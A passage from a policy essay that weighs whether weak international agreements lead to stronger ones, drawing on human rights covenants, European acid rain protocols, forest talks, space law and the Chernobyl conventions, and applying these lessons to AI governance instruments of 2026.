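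Decolonisation was the main reason the delay ended. The UN had 58 members in 1948 and 122 in 1966, and many of the new members wanted binding law against racial discrimination and colonial rule. In December 1965 they secured a convention on racial discrimination, with a committee to examine each party's reports. The Assembly adopted both covenants unanimously on 16 December 1966. Each needed 35 ratifications, and they entered into force in January and March 1976, 27 years after the Declaration.

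This history supports the stepping-stone argument only in part. Governments had planned a declaration and a covenant together from the start, so the Declaration did not have to persuade them to attempt a treaty. The American offer of studies in 1953 comes close to fitting the substitute argument. A change in who could vote broke the deadlock, and a similar change is unlikely among the few states that host frontier developers. The two leading AI powers have also each ratified only one of the two resulting covenants. The United States ratified the one on civil and political rights in 1992, and China ratified the one on economic and social rights in 2001.

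Governments that already agreed with one another moved much faster. In November 1950, Western European states signed a binding human rights convention that provided for a court, and it was in force by 1953.

### Acid rain in Europe

In the late 1960s Swedish scientists blamed sulphur from other countries' power stations for the acid rain that was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. Norway and Sweden wanted binding cuts, but the United Kingdom and West Germany, two of the largest emitters, refused. The convention that governments signed in Geneva in November 1979 therefore required them only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution. It included countries on both sides of the Cold War, partly because the Soviet Union wanted a subject on which East and West could cooperate.

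| Agreement (adopted; in force) | Main duty | What had moved states |
|---|---|---|
| Convention (1979; 1983) | Endeavour to limit air pollution | Evidence that pollution crosses borders; better East–West relations |
| Monitoring protocol (1984; 1988) | Share the cost of a monitoring network | The network needed steady funding |
| First sulphur protocol (1985; 1987) | Cut sulphur to 30% below its 1980 level by 1993 | Dying forests in West Germany; a group of states had already promised the cut |
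| Nitrogen oxides protocol (1988; 1991) | Return to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 | Evidence of further damage; cleaner car engines |
| Second sulphur protocol (1994; 1998) | A different limit for each state | Monitoring data and computer models |
| Gothenburg Protocol (1999; 2005) | National ceilings on four pollutants for 2010 | Models that covered several pollutants at once |

West Germany changed sides in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying alarmed voters. The next year it ordered its power stations to fit expensive filters, which gave its industry a reason to want the same rules abroad. In March 1984 ten governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Others joined them, and within 16 months they had turned the promise into a protocol. The United Kingdom, the United States and Poland stayed out but could not stop the others from adopting it.

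The 1979 convention mattered most for the second sulphur protocol. By then, scientists from East and West had spent more than 15 years tracking where each country's pollution fell. Negotiators used the results to set limits according to the damage each state caused, and the United Kingdom, which had refused a flat 30% cut, accepted a limit set specifically for it. This is good evidence that a weak agreement can produce data that later supports stronger duties. It is weaker evidence that such an agreement builds trust, since West Germany changed its policy because of damage at home.

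The protocols' effect on air pollution is also less certain than the sequence suggests. Some states accepted the 30% cut because they were already on course for it. France, for example, was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power.

### Forests and empty institutions

The leaders of seven rich countries called for a forest convention in 1990. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw this as an attempt to control their land without paying for it, and the Rio summit of 1992 produced only a non-binding statement of principles. Governments continued the discussion in two temporary UN bodies until 2000, when they created a permanent one, the UN Forum on Forests. They gave it five years to consider a legal framework, then failed to agree on one. In 2007 they adopted another non-binding text, and in 2015 they extended the Forum to 2030.

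The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov uses the Forum as an example in his 2020 article on "empty institutions", bodies whose mandates don't allow them to make or carry out policy. In his account, governments create them to hide a failed negotiation. The institution then takes the place of one that might have worked, and its meetings give the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem.

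However, the forest talks had failed before the Forum existed, so nobody can show that it prevented a treaty. Malaysia's objections would have been the same without it. The better evidence that a weak agreement can take the place of a stronger one is that by 1997 many environmental groups had turned against a forest convention because they expected it to make weak standards permanent.

Villalobos and Maas take the danger of empty institutions seriously but suggest that almost any AI agreement might be better than none, because later meetings can fill its gaps. They also admit that some governments treat a treaty's minimum requirements as sufficient.

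### Why old treaties stay as they are

The early history of space law supports the stepping-stone argument. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, and just over three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and others signed a treaty based on it. Three more treaties followed by 1975, on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and registering spacecraft. The process stopped with a 1979 agreement on the Moon, which had only 13 parties by 2014, none of them a leading space power. The UN's space committee has since relied on non-binding texts.

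*Treaty Stasis* (Israel 2014), written when Israel was a lawyer at the US State Department, explains why successful treaties are hard to update. Reopening a treaty that works and has many members is risky because some parties will use the chance to renegotiate other clauses, and parties that do not ratify the changes will remain under the old rules. Governments can also fill the gaps more easily with bilateral deals and declarations. A treaty can therefore become less likely to change as it gets more out of date.

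Israel thinks this may be a sign of health. The basic space rules on ownership and liability were sound, and new activities could fit within them. That defence would not apply to an AI treaty that exempted private companies or national security, because a side agreement cannot add a missing duty to the main text. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers new or amended space treaties politically unrealistic today, though a conference of the parties could add detail without ratification.

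Other ways of reaching a stronger agreement are also limited. In *Change Without Consent*, Crootof (2016) finds that formally amending a treaty, replacing it with a new one or reinterpreting it largely depends on every party's consent. Custom, meaning practice that states come to accept as law, can change a treaty without that consent, but only once the practice exists. Treaties do get replaced, but this can be slow. The World Trade Organization took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade only after 47 years.

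Some treaties are amended often. Governments have amended the main treaty on ship safety 58 times, using a procedure in which silence counts as consent. Among several hundred environmental treaties, those with their own amendment procedure have averaged 1.4 amendments, and those without one 0.1. This does not prove that a procedure leads to more amendments, because negotiators may add one mainly where they expect to need it. An amendment procedure can also leave states with different duties. By about 2023, parties to the treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals had added 20 substances to its list, of which Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11.

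A treaty's wording also affects how easily it can cover new technologies. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) distinguishes general terms, which cover a broad category, from vague ones, whose limits are unclear. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, a 350-word text against chemical weapons, came to cover several new technologies over five decades without amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more than 200 pages long, yet bringing novichok nerve agents under it took a burdensome formal procedure that needed Russia's agreement. Canfil also had 450 legal professionals write advice on a hypothetical new technology under differently worded treaties. When the wording was general, they tended to interpret it the same way, even if their client wanted a loophole. In an AI agreement, "appropriate measures" would be vague, while a ban on any AI system that can disable a power grid without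 human help would be general.

The substitute argument is therefore fairly strong on lock-in, but it explains less well why new treaties have become scarce. According to *Stagnation and Dynamics in International Lawmaking*, states deposited only nine new multilateral treaties with the UN between 2005 and 2010, and none in the following three years. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, finds some evidence that existing treaties have left less to negotiate, but mainly blames the great powers' inability to agree on new binding rules. If that is right, refusing to sign weak AI agreements would not make a strong one more likely.

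### What Chernobyl produced

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's governing board decided on 21 May to convene experts to draft two agreements. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

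The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread radiation across a border. It was in force by 27 October 1986 because only three states had to consent. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* followed in February 1987. It lets each state decide whether to give the help that another requests.

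Neither convention made any reactor safer. Governments negotiated them quickly because the conventions required little and much of the work was already done. The agency had published non-binding guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985. It also had a board that could call experts together in less than four weeks. In this case the weak texts did lead to stronger ones, but only after an accident had made governments want them.

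It took until 1994 for governments to agree on duties to run reactors safely, and the convention that contains those duties relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the convention. Objections from states with many old reactors blocked it, and in February 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

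### Whether AI policy can wait for an accident

The intrusions of 2026 were a mild test of this idea. Within four months of OpenAI's first disclosure, governments and companies had produced the September Call, the White House Accord and the Paris Call, none of which was binding.

A worse accident might produce more, but there are good reasons not to depend on one. Sweden could detect Soviet radiation with its own instruments, whereas some victims of the 2026 intrusions had noticed nothing. A government whose power grid failed might suspect an attack by a rival and speed up its own programme. Rules made after an accident also tend to address only that kind of harm, so those prompted by a hacking disaster might not cover biological misuse. The accident would have to be bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough to leave time for a treaty. If loss of control is as dangerous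 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes, the first clear case could leave no time for one.

Preparing for an accident still takes little effort compared with the rest of arms control, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists steps that governments could begin now as a foundation for later agreements. The Chernobyl experience suggests that governments would need to have ready an agreed definition of a reportable incident, a short notification treaty that can enter into force after a handful of ratifications, and a body with the authority to call an emergency session.

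A treaty that only required notification would have the same limits as the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents. If governments want an accident to lead to safer models, they also have to draft the harder clauses before it happens. These would include clauses that halt similar models until investigators understand the cause, and that give those investigators access. Governments would also need draft national laws that give regulators the necessary powers.

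### What separates the two paths

Fixed review dates force governments to return to a subject after public interest has faded. The 1988 nitrogen protocol required talks on further cuts to begin within six months of its entry into force. But the Forum on Forests also had deadlines, which passed without result. A date therefore helps only if circumstances have changed by the time it arrives.

A scientific body can bring about the change. Stix and Maas describe how, after a plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946, scientists spent years building a shared understanding of missile defence with officials and Soviet colleagues. This work helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Science helped less with forests, where the dispute was about money and sovereignty.

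Triggers that need no new vote would set the duty before anyone knows whom it will hurt. None of these histories includes a pure example, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on evidence. The nearest equivalents are the ozone treaty's adjustments and the tacit consent used for ship safety, which make new votes or ratifications easier but still require a decision. *Article XIV* of the draft AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, would let a majority of the treaty's council change definitions without a formal amendment. Treaties do need ways to adapt, since *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that agreements on nuclear and biological weapons have struggled to keep up with hypersonic missiles and synthetic biology.

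Both of the faster cases, European human rights and sulphur, had a core group of governments that was free to go further. The ten governments in the 1984 sulphur group had their own power stations to clean up. A group with nothing of its own to restrain can set an example but does little to reduce the danger.

Benefits for joining mattered for ozone, where poorer countries received money, but hardly at all for sulphur, where damage at home gave states enough reason to join. Such benefits matter most for states that are not harmed or that expect to gain from other states' restraint.

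| Instrument in 2026 | Fixed review | Scientific body | Trigger without a new vote | Core group | Benefit for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | No | No | No | None | None |
| September Call | No | Proposed | Proposed in outline | 32 states, few with frontier developers | None |
| Paris Call | No | Network of testing institutes | No | 17 states and 10 developers | None yet; Macron wants to add market access |
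| UN panel and dialogue | Yearly meeting | Yes, 40 experts | No | None | None |
| US–China channel | Regular talks | No | No | The two leading powers | Warnings from the other side |
| White House Accord | First deadlines only | No | No | Six companies | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Reports from parties, once in force | No | No | The EU, through its own law | None |

The UN process has the best scientific body and a regular meeting, but neither can make decisions, and its members want different things from it, as in the forest talks. The Paris Call is closer to the sulphur group of 1984 because some of the companies that would have to hold back have signed it, but it sets no date by which signers must make their promises binding. The channel between Washington and Beijing has the right members but few of the other features that help a weak agreement lead to a stronger one.

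The New Delhi Declaration looks most like a substitute for a stronger agreement. Nawar argues that the United States signed it because it was voluntary. If so, building binding duties on it would remove the reason for American participation.

Governments could add some of the missing conditions without a treaty. The states in the Paris Call could set a date in 2027 for putting its testing promises into national law. They could also agree now to meet within days if a model under test breaks into the computer systems of a hospital or power grid, and on what each state would then require of its own developers.
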